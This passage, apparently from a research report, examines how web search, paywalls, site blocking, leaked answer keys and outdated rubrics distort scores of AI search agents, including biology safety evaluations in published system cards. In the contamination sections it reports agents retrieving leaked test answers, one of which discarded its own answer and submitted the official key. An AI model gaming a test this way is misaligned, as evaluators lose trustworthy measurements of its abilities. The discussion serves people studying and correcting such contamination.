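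The 7.56 points probably overstate how quickly answers about science lose their support, because journals normally publish corrections beside the original article and preprint servers keep earlier versions, whereas a shop overwrites its old prices. The figure also doesn't apply to tests that grade answers against a stored rubric without reopening the cited pages. A saved answer keeps its score in such a test, although the rubric may go out of date.

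### One query from twelve institutions

Even if no page changes, an agent's results can change because the search engine ranks the pages differently. If a page drops below the results the agent can see, the agent won't find it unless another query returns it.

Systematic reviewers, who aim to cover all the research on a question by a repeatable method, have worried about changes in search systems for longer than AI evaluators have. In *Which academic search systems are suitable for systematic reviews or meta-analyses?*, Gusenbauer and Haddaway (2019) tested Google Scholar, PubMed and 26 other systems on precision, recall and reproducibility. They could recommend only half without substantial caveats and judged Google Scholar unsuitable as a main search system. In a blog post, *A broken system*, Haddaway and Gusenbauer (2020) added that repeated searches on Google Scholar often retrieve different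 results.

An experiment that began by accident shows most clearly how large the differences can be. On 1 February 2018, a team of ecologists ran an identical query in Web of Science, a subscription database, from three places and got 2,394 hits in Hangzhou, 1,571 in Fuzhou and 7,447 in Denmark. They then ran a larger test, described in *Irreproducibility in searches of scientific literature* (Pozsgai, Lövei and colleagues, 2021). On a single day in April 2018, people at 12 institutions in eight countries sent the same two queries about ecosystem services to four search platforms. They used three web browsers and repeated the searches after clearing the browsers' stored data. For each platform, the team calculated how far the number of hits deviated from that platform's average.

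| Platform | Average deviation, simple query | Average deviation, complex query |
|---|---|---|
| Scopus | 0% | 0% |
| PubMed | 0.035% | 0% |
| Web of Science | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Google Scholar | 98.1% | 85.3% |

PubMed's small deviation came from its daily update, which happened during the experiment. The deviation vanished when the team analysed searches from before and after the update separately. Web of Science also updated that day, but its results still differed between institutions after the same correction, probably because the institutions had paid for different packages, Pozsgai and colleagues think. Neither the browser nor the stored data had a significant effect.

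The PubMed update shows how a small change in an index can affect an agent. It added six papers to a list of about 2,880, an increase of 0.2%. But PubMed listed the newest records first, so if an agent read only the first page of 20 results, six of them, or 30%, could be new.

The Google Scholar row needs more caution because it describes the total number of hits, which hardly matters to an agent that reads ten of them. Pozsgai and colleagues call the first 20 papers from Google Scholar "relatively consistent", but on their own measure of dissimilarity these lists varied more than those from any other platform. In a smaller study, *Searching for Programme theories for a realist evaluation*, two researchers independently searched for tools that assess the risk of pressure ulcers and screened the first five pages. Their Google Scholar results were identical, but in ordinary Google, 22 results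 for one of the queries appeared for only one of the researchers. The studies don't really conflict, because two people with two queries are much less likely to run into differences than 12 institutions in eight countries.

*Web searching for systematic reviews* states, for health research, the common rule of thumb that bibliographic databases return the same results to everyone, while web search results vary with the date, the user and the algorithm. The experiment supports this rule for PubMed and Scopus but contradicts it for Web of Science. An agent restricted to searching PubMed directly should therefore be easier to test repeatably than one that relies on a general search engine, but it cannot find explanations on ordinary websites.

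A change in search ranking can raise or lower an agent's scores, and the direction can't be predicted. Some gains and losses will cancel out across a hundred tasks, but a search company's new algorithm applies to every task at once. If it favours recent pages or plain language, for example, the overall score shifts in one direction, and adding more tasks doesn't average out that shift.

### When a search service closes

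Evaluators who build their own harness usually reach a search engine through an API, an interface that lets a program send queries and receive results. The company that runs the API can withdraw it, as Microsoft did with the Bing Search APIs in 2025. Neowin's *Microsoft pulls plug on Bing Search APIs* explains that they were popular with developers because Google did not offer its search results that way.

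Microsoft announced on 12 May 2025 that it would retire the Bing Search APIs on 11 August, which gave customers about 90 days, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11*. Microsoft said it would decommission all existing instances, in a notice quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Search APIs To Retire August 11, 2025*. But larger customers such as the search engine DuckDuckGo would reportedly keep their access, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs*.

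Microsoft suggested a replacement, Grounding with Bing Search, which works inside its own service for building AI agents. PPC Land reports that it costs significantly more. For an evaluator, losing access to the results matters more than the price. In a public post that Neowin reproduces, the writer warns that the replacement gives developers and end users no access to the raw content. The old interface returned a list of hits that a harness could store. If a service passes the results to a model without showing them to the developer, the evaluator can't record what the agent saw or later find the search at which two runs diverged.

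An evaluator who ran a test through the old interface in June 2025 couldn't repeat it in September, even with the same model weights, prompts and tasks. Switching to another provider changes the index, the ranking and the format of the results. The score may rise or fall, and the new score alone doesn't show how much of the change came from the switch. The only clean way to measure that is to run the same model through both services while both still work. The notice period gave evaluators three months to do this, provided they had noticed the announcement and kept the old model available.

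### Subscriptions and open access

A search often leads to a page that contains only the abstract. Universities and companies pay for subscriptions, and publishers commonly recognise subscribers by the network a request comes from, so the same link shows the full article to a reader on a subscribing university's network and only the abstract to a reader at home. An agent has the access rights of the network it runs on, or of the service that fetches pages for it.

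Suppose two laboratories run an identical agent on the same afternoon and ask it how to count pollen grains in honey. The rubric has ten points: four appear in abstracts and six only in methods sections. The first laboratory uses a university network with all the relevant subscriptions, and its agent scores 90%. The second uses a rented server without them, and its agent scores 40% despite reporting everything it could reach. Neither laboratory has made a mistake.

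Most records in large open collections lack full text. Judging by Europe PMC's counts of abstracts and full-text articles, an agent limited to that index could read the whole article for at most about three records in ten. Most methods and results tables are in the missing text. Aggregation depends on such details more than answering a simple factual question does, so paywalls probably lower scores more on aggregation assessments than on tests with short answers.

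Biomedicine is shifting towards open access, partly because of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds a large share of American medical research. Its current public access policy took effect on 1 July 2025. When a journal accepts a paper from NIH-funded research on or after that date, the accepted manuscript must be free to read in PubMed Central, the NIH's online archive, as soon as the journal publishes the article. The previous policy allowed a delay of up to 12 months.

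The policy raises scores gradually and unevenly. A paper published in October 2025 under the new rule was free to read that month, whereas the old rule could have kept it closed until October 2026. A paper from 2019 was already free under the old rule. The gain is therefore concentrated on findings less than a year old, which are also the least likely to be in a model's training data. If an evaluator compares a run from early 2025 with one from late 2026, part of any improvement on recent biomedical papers may come from this rule. Scores would jump suddenly if a publisher opened its whole archive, and drop if one ended a period of free access.

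The right network to test from depends on the question. A developer who wants to know what an ordinary customer could obtain should test from an ordinary connection. That test understates what the agent could do for someone with university access. Either kind of connection is defensible, but readers need to know which one the evaluator used. Pozsgai and colleagues recommend that reviewers report the institution or network from which they searched, along with the exact time and database. Of the 20 recent systematic reviews they checked, only two gave the date of the search and none gave the location.

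### When a blocked page looks like a weak agent

Some pages that people can read for free are closed to programs. A site owner can publish a file, robots.txt, that sets out which automated visitors may fetch which pages, and crawlers that follow the convention skip the rest. The site's server can also refuse a request or require a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from machines. If the site refuses the search company's crawler, the page may never enter the index, and the agent's searches won't find it. If it refuses the agent's page reader, the agent gets the title and a snippet but can't open the page. Publishers and preprint servers set their own rules and can change them at any time.

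*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* counted how often an agent's steps were blocked. The team recorded every step taken by an agent based on the model MiroThinker-30B on four sets of search questions, with about a hundred tasks in each. They then searched the logs for refusals, CAPTCHAs and firewall messages. The percentages of blocked steps below are calculated from the paper's counts.

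| Question set | Steps | Steps blocked by the site | Steps that hit a missing page | Tasks answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 4,666 | 392 (8.4%) | 0 | 17% |
| BrowseComp-zh | 6,170 | 437 (7.1%) | 1 | 42% |
| GAIA (text only) | 4,362 | 30 (0.7%) | 39 | 63% |
| XBench-DS | 4,376 | 268 (6.1%) | 2 | 73% |

On BrowseComp, sites blocked the agent almost four times per task. The share of pages refused is higher than the table shows, because many steps are searches, which websites can't block. Missing pages were much rarer than blocks, with 42 in total against 1,127. Search engines presumably drop most dead pages from their indexes, but blocked pages can stay in the results, where the agent can keep trying to open them.

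Blocks alone don't determine how well an agent does. The agent met them nearly as often on XBench-DS as on the two BrowseComp sets and still answered 73% of the tasks correctly. The team observed that agents often recover by trying another route, but each attempt uses some of their limited steps and time. In *EverydayBench*, one agent averaged 79.0% on 25 tasks when it had 3,000 seconds and 73.5% when it had 900. The sample is small, but it suggests that time spent waiting for slow or blocked sites could by itself lower an agent's score.

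An evaluator who sees only the final answer can easily blame the model for such losses. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis* separates technical failures from reasoning failures for this reason. Its list of reasoning failures includes relying on search snippets without opening the source, stopping before the evidence is complete, and filling gaps from memory when the sources don't provide enough. An agent might also do all three after several sites had refused it access. The finished report would be missing the same facts in either case, and only the log would show the refusals.

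*ScholarGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects several warnings of this kind from earlier work. It cites *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) for the observation that failures in such evaluations frequently come from blocking and timeouts, not from deficiencies of the model. It also reports that broken links and inconsistent search interfaces were enough to make leading models fail in CiteME, a test in which a model has to identify the paper that a passage cites. Shen and colleagues use these cases to argue for their own test environment, which replaces the web with a fixed set of papers, so they have some reason to emphasize such failures. The step counts above independently support the general point, though they don't show how many wrong answers the blocks caused.

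Evaluators can partly solve this problem through their rules for failed runs. *EverydayBench* discards any attempt interrupted by a timeout or software error and repeats it until a run finishes cleanly. A run that finishes without a valid result scores zero. Repeating interrupted runs keeps crashes from lowering an agent's score, but it doesn't help when a site refuses every request, because that run finishes normally and its lower score still counts.

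In a safety assessment, this error makes a system look safer than it is. Suppose an agent scores 40% because sites blocked half the pages it needed, and the evaluator reports that it can't assemble the account. If one large site later allows automated access, the same agent could score 70% without any change to the model. The evaluator could have anticipated this by giving the agent the text of the pages it failed to open, where the evaluator has lawful access to them, and letting it finish the task. If the score rises sharply, lack of access was limiting the agent. If it barely changes, the agent couldn't use the material even when it had it, so the low score does reflect a limit of the model.

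## Answer keys that leak onto the web or go out of date

A web page that contains a test's answers can make an agent look stronger than it is, because the agent can copy what the evaluator wanted it to work out. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem search-time contamination, which occurs when an agent retrieves clues to an answer during the test from material derived from the test itself. It is separate from the older problem of test questions appearing in the training data, and it can affect even a model that came out long before the test did.

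### Telling a leak from a find

In a test of reasoning, almost any web page that contains the answer spoils the question. An aggregation assessment, however, asks the agent to find answers on the web, so they ought to be there. In the invented question about a garden bird's migration, for example, the ten rubric points are spread over seven papers. The agent can fairly use any of these papers, but not a page that reproduces the rubric, which would exist only because of the test.

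CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines solution contamination by reference to the real setting that a test imitates. It occurs when an agent solves a task with information beyond what the evaluator intended and what the real setting would offer. The two definitions usually agree, and under both, contamination matters because the tasks in a test stand in for a much larger number of untested tasks. Ordinary papers cover tested and untested topics alike, so an agent that benefits from them in the test would also benefit elsewhere. A leaked rubric helps only with the tested topic, so the score no longer indicates how well the agent would do on other tasks.

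Suppose a review article already gathers all ten points about the bird. If its author didn't know about the test, using the article is fair under either definition, but the score now reflects finding and reading one page instead of combining seven. Evaluators should count the result if they want to know whether a user could get the account, but report the task separately or replace it if they want to know whether the agent can combine scattered sources.

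Online discussions of a test are harder to classify. A forum post can safely say that the test includes a bird question and that most models do badly on it, but adding that they all miss the paper on moulting reveals part of the answer. In its system card for deep research, OpenAI describes similar borderline cases from hacking exercises. Some agents came across partial solutions without looking for them. Others looked for solutions but found only those to different exercises, which OpenAI thinks should not count as contamination. Whether the retrieved text supplied part of the answer is therefore a better criterion than what the agent was trying to do. If a post reveals one point of a ten-point rubric, the evaluator can set aside that point and keep the other nine.

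The two definitions conflict when the person who wrote a question also publishes on its topic. Scientists tend to write questions about their own field, and an agent can fairly use a paper that predates the test, whoever wrote it. But suppose the biologist who collected the seven papers for the rubric then turns them into a review built on the same ten points. The review is contamination in the sense of Han and colleagues, because it derives from the test. It is also a real publication that anyone interested in the bird could find, so it arguably belongs to CAISI's realistic setting. The argument from untested tasks favours treating the review as contamination, since it was written only because its topic was in the test, and neighbouring topics got no such review. The evaluator could leave the result out of the average but keep it as a record of what people can obtain on this topic.

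### How often agents find the key

Han and colleagues tested three search agents from the company Perplexity in May and June 2025. They used Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions from over a hundred fields), SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions, run four times). Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA are available only on request at Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets, but other users had uploaded open copies with the answers. The team logged every source the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if any source had a Hugging Face address containing the test's name.

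| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

The team acknowledges that the method is crude. It misses copies on every other site. It could also produce false alarms, because the program looks for the letters "hle" in the address and would flag a dataset with "athletes" in its address. According to the logs, some of the hits did matter. In one run the agent had calculated its own answer, then found the official one and submitted that instead.

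On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the others. Those questions might simply have been easier, so the team blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by approximately 15%. The effect on a whole test depends on how many questions leak as well as on how much each leak helps:

$$\Delta S = c\,(a_{\text{leak}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

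Here $c$ is the share of contaminated questions, $a_{\text{leak}}$ is the agent's accuracy on them when it can reach the leak, and $a_{\text{clean}}$ is its accuracy on the same questions when it can't. If we read the 15% as percentage points, a contaminated share of 3.4% adds about half a point to the overall score. That is small, but Han and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2 points on this test.

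Hugging Face may not be the only source of leaks. The team also limited the search to pages dated before each test's release. On Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, scores stayed well above those without search but fell below those with ordinary search, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam. If the date filter worked, which is uncertain because it depends on the dates recorded for each page, pages from after the release had raised the scores with ordinary search. Some of these pages presumably repeated or discussed the test. Others may have added new knowledge, which would not be contamination, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

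Contamination rates also depend on the harness. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a link to Hugging Face, and the team suspects that their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, a routine improvement to a page reader could raise an agent's contamination rate, and therefore its score, even if the model and the web stayed the same.

### Three kinds of leak in medical questions

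In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of leak and detect each differently, because a web address that contains a test's name doesn't prove that the agent saw an answer there.

| Kind of leak | What the agent retrieves | How the team detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result whose address points to test material | Compares addresses with a list of sites and keywords |
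| Question context | A page with the question's wording or source passage, but not the answer | Divides the length of the longest passage shared by page and question by the length of the question |
| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its answer | Has a language model judge whether the page pairs the exact question with the correct answer |

The language model must not count a similar question with different details as an answer leak, or general literature from which someone could deduce the answer. People who checked its results on one set of questions agreed with about 95% of the leaks it reported. On part of another set, it found 83% of the leaks that people had found.

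The team ran Tongyi Deep Research, a publicly available agent, on 6,803 questions from six medical sets. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Question set | Year | Questions | Questions with an explicit answer leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2020 | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) |
| MMLU (medical part) | 2021 | 544 | 42 (7.7%) |
| MedMCQA | 2022 | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) |
| MedXpertQA | 2025 | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) |
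| Humanity's Last Exam (biology and chemistry) | 2025 | 149 | 3 (2.0%) |
| Medbullets | 2025 | 298 | 9 (3.0%) |

Agents use leaked answers when they find them. On MedQA, the agent's provisional answer was correct in 8% of cases when it opened a page containing the leaked answer, and in 90% one turn later. With pages that contained only the question's context, the figure rose from 5% to 23%. Both increases are somewhat overstated because the agent often gives no provisional answer mid-search, which the team counts as wrong.

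Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.83%) and its score on those not flagged for any kind of leak (20.78%). But only three of the 149 had an explicit answer leak, so copied answers can account for two points at most. Nearly all the other flagged questions had only a suspicious address among the search results. The list of suspicious addresses includes the entire code-sharing site GitHub and words as general as "test" and "question". The same subtraction for MedMCQA gives minus 2.9 points, and leaked answers are unlikely to have lowered the score.

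The explicit leaks give a better estimate of the effect on scores. On MedMCQA, the agent correctly answered about 95% of the questions whose answers had leaked and about 85% of the rest. If the two groups are equally difficult, the leaks added roughly two and a half percentage points to the agent's overall score. MedMCQA had by far the most leaks of any question set, and its questions come from medical entrance exams that preparation sites reproduce freely.

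A high rate of leakage can also have almost no effect on the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without. In the formula, $c$ was large, but $a_{\text{clean}}$ was already so high that leaks could raise the score only slightly.

These methods need changes before anyone applies them to an aggregation assessment. Question-context leakage includes retrieving the article from which someone wrote the question, which is what the agent should find in an aggregation assessment. An evaluator who adopted the three kinds of leakage unchanged would therefore penalise agents for succeeding. The penalty could be large. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, had no leaks on 100 MedQA questions, but the team counted 65 on 100 questions written from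 PubMed abstracts (the main text gives 78%). Finding the abstract spoils a test of reasoning but is the correct result in a test of searching.

The rule for explicit answers transfers better because it accepts literature that only helps with the answer. But a rubric point such as "the birds travel at night" will also appear in ordinary papers, so a match with one point doesn't show that the rubric has leaked. The evaluator would have to look for the question's wording, or for several points in the rubric's phrasing and order. A canary string, a unique and meaningless sequence of characters placed in the rubric file, would make copies easier to recognise unless someone removed it. Han and colleagues found that people had removed the strings from copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA before uploading them.

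### Why leaks accumulate

As more people use a public test, its questions appear in more places. Users upload copies, papers quote examples, and forums discuss the hard ones. Researchers who publish their agents' logs may add the questions, and sometimes the answers, to another site. Han and colleagues released their logs and recommend that others do so too, so that outsiders can check for contamination, but they warn that logs spread test material. An evaluator therefore can't fully keep a test off the web while letting outsiders audit it.

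Even if each copy is hard to find, the chance of meeting at least one of them grows quickly. With $n$ copies and a chance $q$ of retrieving any one of them, it is

$$P(\text{at least one copy}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

if the copies are independent. For $q = 1\%$, ten copies give a chance of 9.6% and fifty copies give 39.5%. Real copies are not independent, because a query that finds one will often find others, so the chance probably grows more slowly than this.

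The medical sets partly support the idea that older tests leak more. The agent came across explicit answers for 14.9% of the questions in the three sets from 2020 to 2022 and for 1.2% in the three from 2025. But most of the difference comes from MedMCQA. Without it, the figure for the older sets is 4.2%, and of the three older sets, the oldest leaks least. The date for Medbullets is also misleading, because its questions first appeared on social media between April 2022 and December 2023. The source of a test's questions seems to matter at least as much as its age. Neither team followed a single test over several years, which would show directly whether leakage grows.

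Leaks can also shrink. Han and colleagues asked for several of the copies they had found to be removed or restricted, and they note that this may keep others from reproducing their results. A model tested before such a removal could have an advantage over one tested afterwards.

The surest protection is to keep the questions and rubric off the internet. Some of the tests OpenAI uses for safety decisions were written in-house or by a contractor and never published, and OpenAI considers them uncontaminated. But another scientist could still publish a review that covers the same ten points.

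### Correcting a published score

Evaluators who find a leak after publishing a result must decide what to do with the score. CAISI found agents retrieving published solutions in its own tests, though it judged successful cheating relatively rare on most of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, records two corrections to the model's BrowseComp results. Anthropic changed the scores on 6 March, after an improved detection method flagged more cases of what the company calls "unintended solutions".

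| Set-up | Original score | Flagged questions | What Anthropic did | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 83.97% | 3 | Marked all three answers wrong | 83.73% |
| Several agents working together | 86.81% | 11 | Removed the leaks and ran the questions again; 8 answers were still correct | 86.57% |

Each set-up lost three questions, or 0.24 points, but under different rules. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong in the second set-up too, the score would have dropped by 0.87 points to about 85.9%. Marking an answer wrong assumes that the agent couldn't have solved the question without the leak, which was false for eight of the 11. Rerunning the questions gives a fairer estimate of the agent's ability, though the agent gets a second attempt and searches a later version of the web.

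These changes are too small to affect most conclusions because Anthropic already had checks in place. For Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked a list of sites in both the search tool and the page reader, had another model review every transcript, and checked the flagged ones by hand. The improved method still found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. The changelog gives corrections only for Opus 4.6. If the older models in the same comparison went through a less sensitive check, the corrected figures slightly favour them.

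An evaluator may not need to correct a score exactly for leaked answers to make a safety decision. They can calculate the score twice, counting every suspicious answer first as correct and then as wrong. If both results fall on the same side of the threshold, the leak doesn't affect the decision. OpenAI did the first of these calculations when it tested the hacking skills of its deep research agent. Its highest estimate stayed below the threshold for high risk, even with the contaminated attempts included.

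### Correct answers that the key marks wrong

A key can also be wrong because the facts have changed since someone wrote it. OpenAI met this problem when it tested the same agent on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that it uses to measure how often a model makes things up. Some answers counted as made up were accurate, because the test set was out of date. For example, the agent might correctly name more of a well-known person's children than the key listed. OpenAI concluded that the published rate of made-up answers was too high but did not say by how much.

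OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which also restates an earlier score on laboratory protocols after removing more leaks, describes a second case. ChatGPT agent answered 91.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 95.4% for the older o3 with browsing. OpenAI examined the answers and found some where the newer agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the key, such as points on which Wikipedia may be inaccurate. The four-point gap is roughly 170 questions, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of them had a faulty key, so ChatGPT agent may still be worse at this task. It also scored lower on PersonQA (94.3% against 96.6%).

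The PersonQA answers were once correct, whereas an answer key that repeats a mistake from Wikipedia may have been wrong from the start. In both cases, an agent that searches more carefully is more likely to lose points. As agents get better at finding current and primary sources, they will lose more points to such flaws.

### How a biology rubric goes out of date

Neither PersonQA nor SimpleQA shows how quickly a rubric for biology ages, but the earlier example of counting pollen grains in honey illustrates how an outdated one would affect scores. The agent named an older method in February and the new, faster one in April. If the evaluator had written the key in January, the February answer would earn full marks and the April answer none. The score would fall even though the April answer is better, because the key predates the new method.

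When a journal corrects a published paper, an outdated answer key may reward memory over search. Suppose a paper reports that the garden bird flies 410 kilometres in a night, and the journal later corrects this typing error to 140. If the rubric still lists 410, an agent that reads the corrected article loses the point, while a model that learned the first version in training and answers from memory gets it. As with the Wikipedia articles, the model may have learned the old version best.

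An out-of-date answer key can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose that two of the ten points in a rubric are out of date, and that agents A and B each cover six of the other eight. A relies on memory, gives both of the old answers, and scores 80%. B finds both of the new answers and scores 60%. After the evaluator updates the key, A scores 60% and B scores 80%.

Retractions can make scores too low or too high. If a journal retracts one of the seven papers and the rubric still gives a point for its finding, an agent that omits the finding or reports the retraction loses that point, while an agent that repeats the finding gains a point for a claim that may be false. In a safety assessment, the first error understates what the system can do, and the second overstates it because the agent's account includes a step that might not work. Other findings may also depend on the retracted one,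 which would make several points unreliable.

Removing a point from the answer key changes earlier scores. An agent that had seven of ten points now has either six of nine (67%) or seven of nine (78%), depending on whether it had earned the removed point. The evaluator can't tell which from the old total alone, so they have to keep the verdict on each point. If a point is revised rather than removed, the evaluator also needs the saved answers to grade them against the new wording.

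An expert can find outdated points in the key by reading the answers that the grader marked wrong, starting with those that cite a source newer than the key. The expert should do this for every model in the comparison. If the expert rereads only the newest model's answers, that model will regain marks that an older model would also have regained, and the evaluator will overstate the progress between them. A newer source may also be wrong. The pollen method comes from a preprint, and another laboratory may fail to reproduce its speed. Until specialists agree, the fairest key accepts both methods and records the date it began accepting both.

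## What published biological assessments disclose

When developers release a large model, they usually publish a system card, a report on the tests they ran beforehand. Its biology section tends to mix tests in which search hardly matters with a few that depend on it. To repeat one of these tests a year later, an evaluator has to know the model version, the tools and the run dates. The cards for OpenAI's deep research agent, its later ChatGPT agent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 describe the models fairly well and the tools in part, but their biology sections give no run dates.

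### Deep research, February 2025

OpenAI published the system card for its deep research agent on 25 February 2025. It covers six main biological tests, five of which use multiple-choice or short-answer questions. OpenAI had kept some of the questions off the internet and took others from published sets. The card describes how browsing affected the score on most of the tests.

| Test | Questions already online? | Effect of browsing |
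|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | No | Raised the score; no amount in the text |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | No | Added 4 points |
| ProtocolQA, rewritten as open questions (108) | Yes, in an earlier form | 28% with, 27% without |
| BioLP-Bench, on laboratory protocols | Yes | 2-point difference |
| WMDP, biology part (1,520) | Yes | 90% with, 3 points less without |

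The direction of the change in the second row is uncertain because OpenAI reports a 4-point gain from browsing but lists the scores as 68% with browsing and 72% without it, which would be a loss.

These effects are much smaller than the one in *EMBL AI Librarian*, where ordinary web search raised a model's score by more than 50 points. Most tests in the table have questions about what went wrong in an experiment or what a specialist would know, and few of the answers require combining information from scattered papers. The tests are therefore poor measures of aggregation, but they are also less sensitive to some changes in the web. If an agent loses three points without web access, paywalls and dead links are unlikely to lower its score by much more. A leaked answer key, however, could raise it by far more than three points.

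OpenAI took the small gaps on the published tests as a sign that leaked answers had made little difference. This is weak evidence, because browsing can help and hurt at the same time. If leaks gave the agent five extra answers on ProtocolQA and misleading pages made it miss four others, the gap would still be about one point. OpenAI checked its hacking exercises more directly. It discarded the runs in which the agent had found hints or solutions online, and the success rate on university-level exercises fell from 56.8% to 39%. After that correction, the agent did no better with browsing than without it, within the margin of error. The biology section doesn't report how many runs found hints or solutions online.

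OpenAI wrote that it was investing in blocking sites that contain answers, building classifiers to estimate the effect of leaks, and writing new tests that never go online. The card does not indicate that a block was already in place for the biological tests, so an evaluator who repeats them with a blocklist would probably be using a different harness from OpenAI's.

An outsider could repeat only a small part of this work. Anyone can get the published tests, but only OpenAI and its partners have the unpublished ones, which give cleaner results. An outsider who repeated the long questions about hazardous biology with the launched model would mostly measure refusals. That model refused so reliably that it scored zero on the practical steps, while the research version, which lacked the added safety training, scored above 20% in every category even without browsing. The grader was also internal,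 a version of o1-preview from before its safety training.

OpenAI ran its tests throughout development and ran a final round before launch, so two browsing scores in the same chart may come from different weeks or months.

The card's closest thing to an assessment of aggregation is the opinion of biosecurity experts from Signature Science, a contractor that assesses security risks in the life sciences. They considered the older model o1 good at gathering biological knowledge and thought that deep research went a step further by connecting separate sources. Their judgement came without a score for either ability, so nobody can repeat it as a measurement, but it bears more directly on the safety question than most of the percentages in the table.

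### Ten literature questions for ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combines the research agent with a browser it can operate. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology, a level that triggers extra safeguards, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It made this decision because of a series of small improvements over models that were already close to the "High" threshold. When a decision rests on small improvements, it is important to know whether they are real.

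The clearest evidence of such a difference came from SecureBio, which designs biosecurity tests. Eight of its staff used a helpful-only version of the agent through the ChatGPT platform. They found it about as good as the older o3 on tasks where using multiple sources helps little, and better on tasks where it helps a lot.

One of their tests was World-Class Biology, a set of extremely hard questions that serves as a harmless stand-in for riskier work. SecureBio selected ten questions that depend mainly on a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. The information needed might appear in a single publication or be spread across a specific group of papers. The agent answered four of the ten correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 correct over ten runs.

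To see whether luck could explain this, suppose that the agent was no better than o3 and had a 15% chance on every question, independently of the others. The probability of at least four correct answers is then

$$P(X \ge 4) = 1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}\,0.15^{k}\,0.85^{10-k} \approx 0.050$$

An agent with no advantage over o3 would have a 19.7% chance of getting zero answers correct, 34.7% of getting one, 27.6% of getting two and 13.0% of getting three. That leaves a 5.0% chance of doing this well, with four or more correct.

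That figure assumes the questions are equally hard. If o3 had a 30% chance of answering each of five questions correctly and no chance on the rest, its average would still be 1.5, but it would score four or more only 3.1% of the time. For a fixed average of 1.5, such a score is most likely when the chances are equal, so uneven difficulty strengthens the case for a real improvement.

A high score by chance is more likely when one cause affects all ten questions at once. Suppose the search engine ranks the relevant papers well on half of all days and badly on the others, so that the agent's chance of answering each question correctly is 25% on a good day and 5% on a bad one. The average remains 15%, but the probability of four or more correct answers rises to about 11%. The agent apparently took the ten questions only once, so SecureBio may have tested it on a good day.

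### Choosing questions that the older model fails

The choice of questions probably favoured the newer system. A model that fails a question several times may be unable to answer it or may just have been unlucky, and a set of questions chosen because the model failed them will include both kinds. SecureBio counted a question as hard if o3 answered it correctly in at most three of ten runs. If o3 had a 25% chance of answering each question correctly in a large pool, it would score about 19% in those runs on the questions that met this rule, and its score on them would return to 25% in fresh runs.

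The table shows how much the calculation depends on o3's true chance.

| o3's true chance per question | Probability that an equally good agent gets 4 or more of 10 |
|---|---|
| 15% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 12.1% |
| 25% | 22.4% |

OpenAI doesn't state whether SecureBio calculated the average of 1.5 from the same o3 runs it had used to choose the questions, or ran o3 again after choosing them. If it used the same runs, the first row is too favourable to the new agent. Selection wouldn't bias an average from new runs.

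Another SecureBio result suggests that selection wasn't the whole explanation. SecureBio gave the agent 15 virology questions that o3 had also usually failed, and the agent failed them too. If o3 had mostly been unlucky on the questions it failed, the newer agent should have got some of these right. The agent did improve on questions whose answers were in the literature, as one would expect from a system that searches better. The World-Class Biology result is therefore moderate evidence of a real gain in finding and using papers, but it gives little idea of its size, because four correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 74%.

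Even a real gain may not come from the model. OpenAI doesn't give dates for either system's runs or state whether o3 could search the web during its ten runs. If it couldn't, access to search might account for the whole difference. If it could but ran a few months earlier, the agent searched a newer web. Those months would probably make little difference to questions about papers that had long been available, so the missing information about o3's tools matters more than the missing dates.

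SecureBio's staff worked by hand in a chat window, which probably explains why they ran the agent so few times. Running each system ten times over the same days, with the same access to search, would have removed most of the doubt. If the agent had then answered correctly in 40 of 100 attempts and o3 in 15 of 100, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

### A lowered score and a product that changed

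In the same card, published in July, OpenAI lowered an earlier score for o3 after what it calls further decontamination. When it released o3, it had plotted a score of 43% on the open version of ProtocolQA for a helpful-only version with browsing. The new value appears only in a chart, but OpenAI states that every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience. The correction may have involved only a couple of the 108 questions, but it moved o3 from just above that median to below it.

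This score could have fallen without any change to the model or the question set in the formula for $S$. If OpenAI discarded the affected answers or marked them as failed, only the grading, $G$, changed. If it blocked more sites and ran o3 again, the harness and the date changed as well. OpenAI doesn't explain the procedure, so an outsider can't tell whether the lower figure comes from the old run or a new one.

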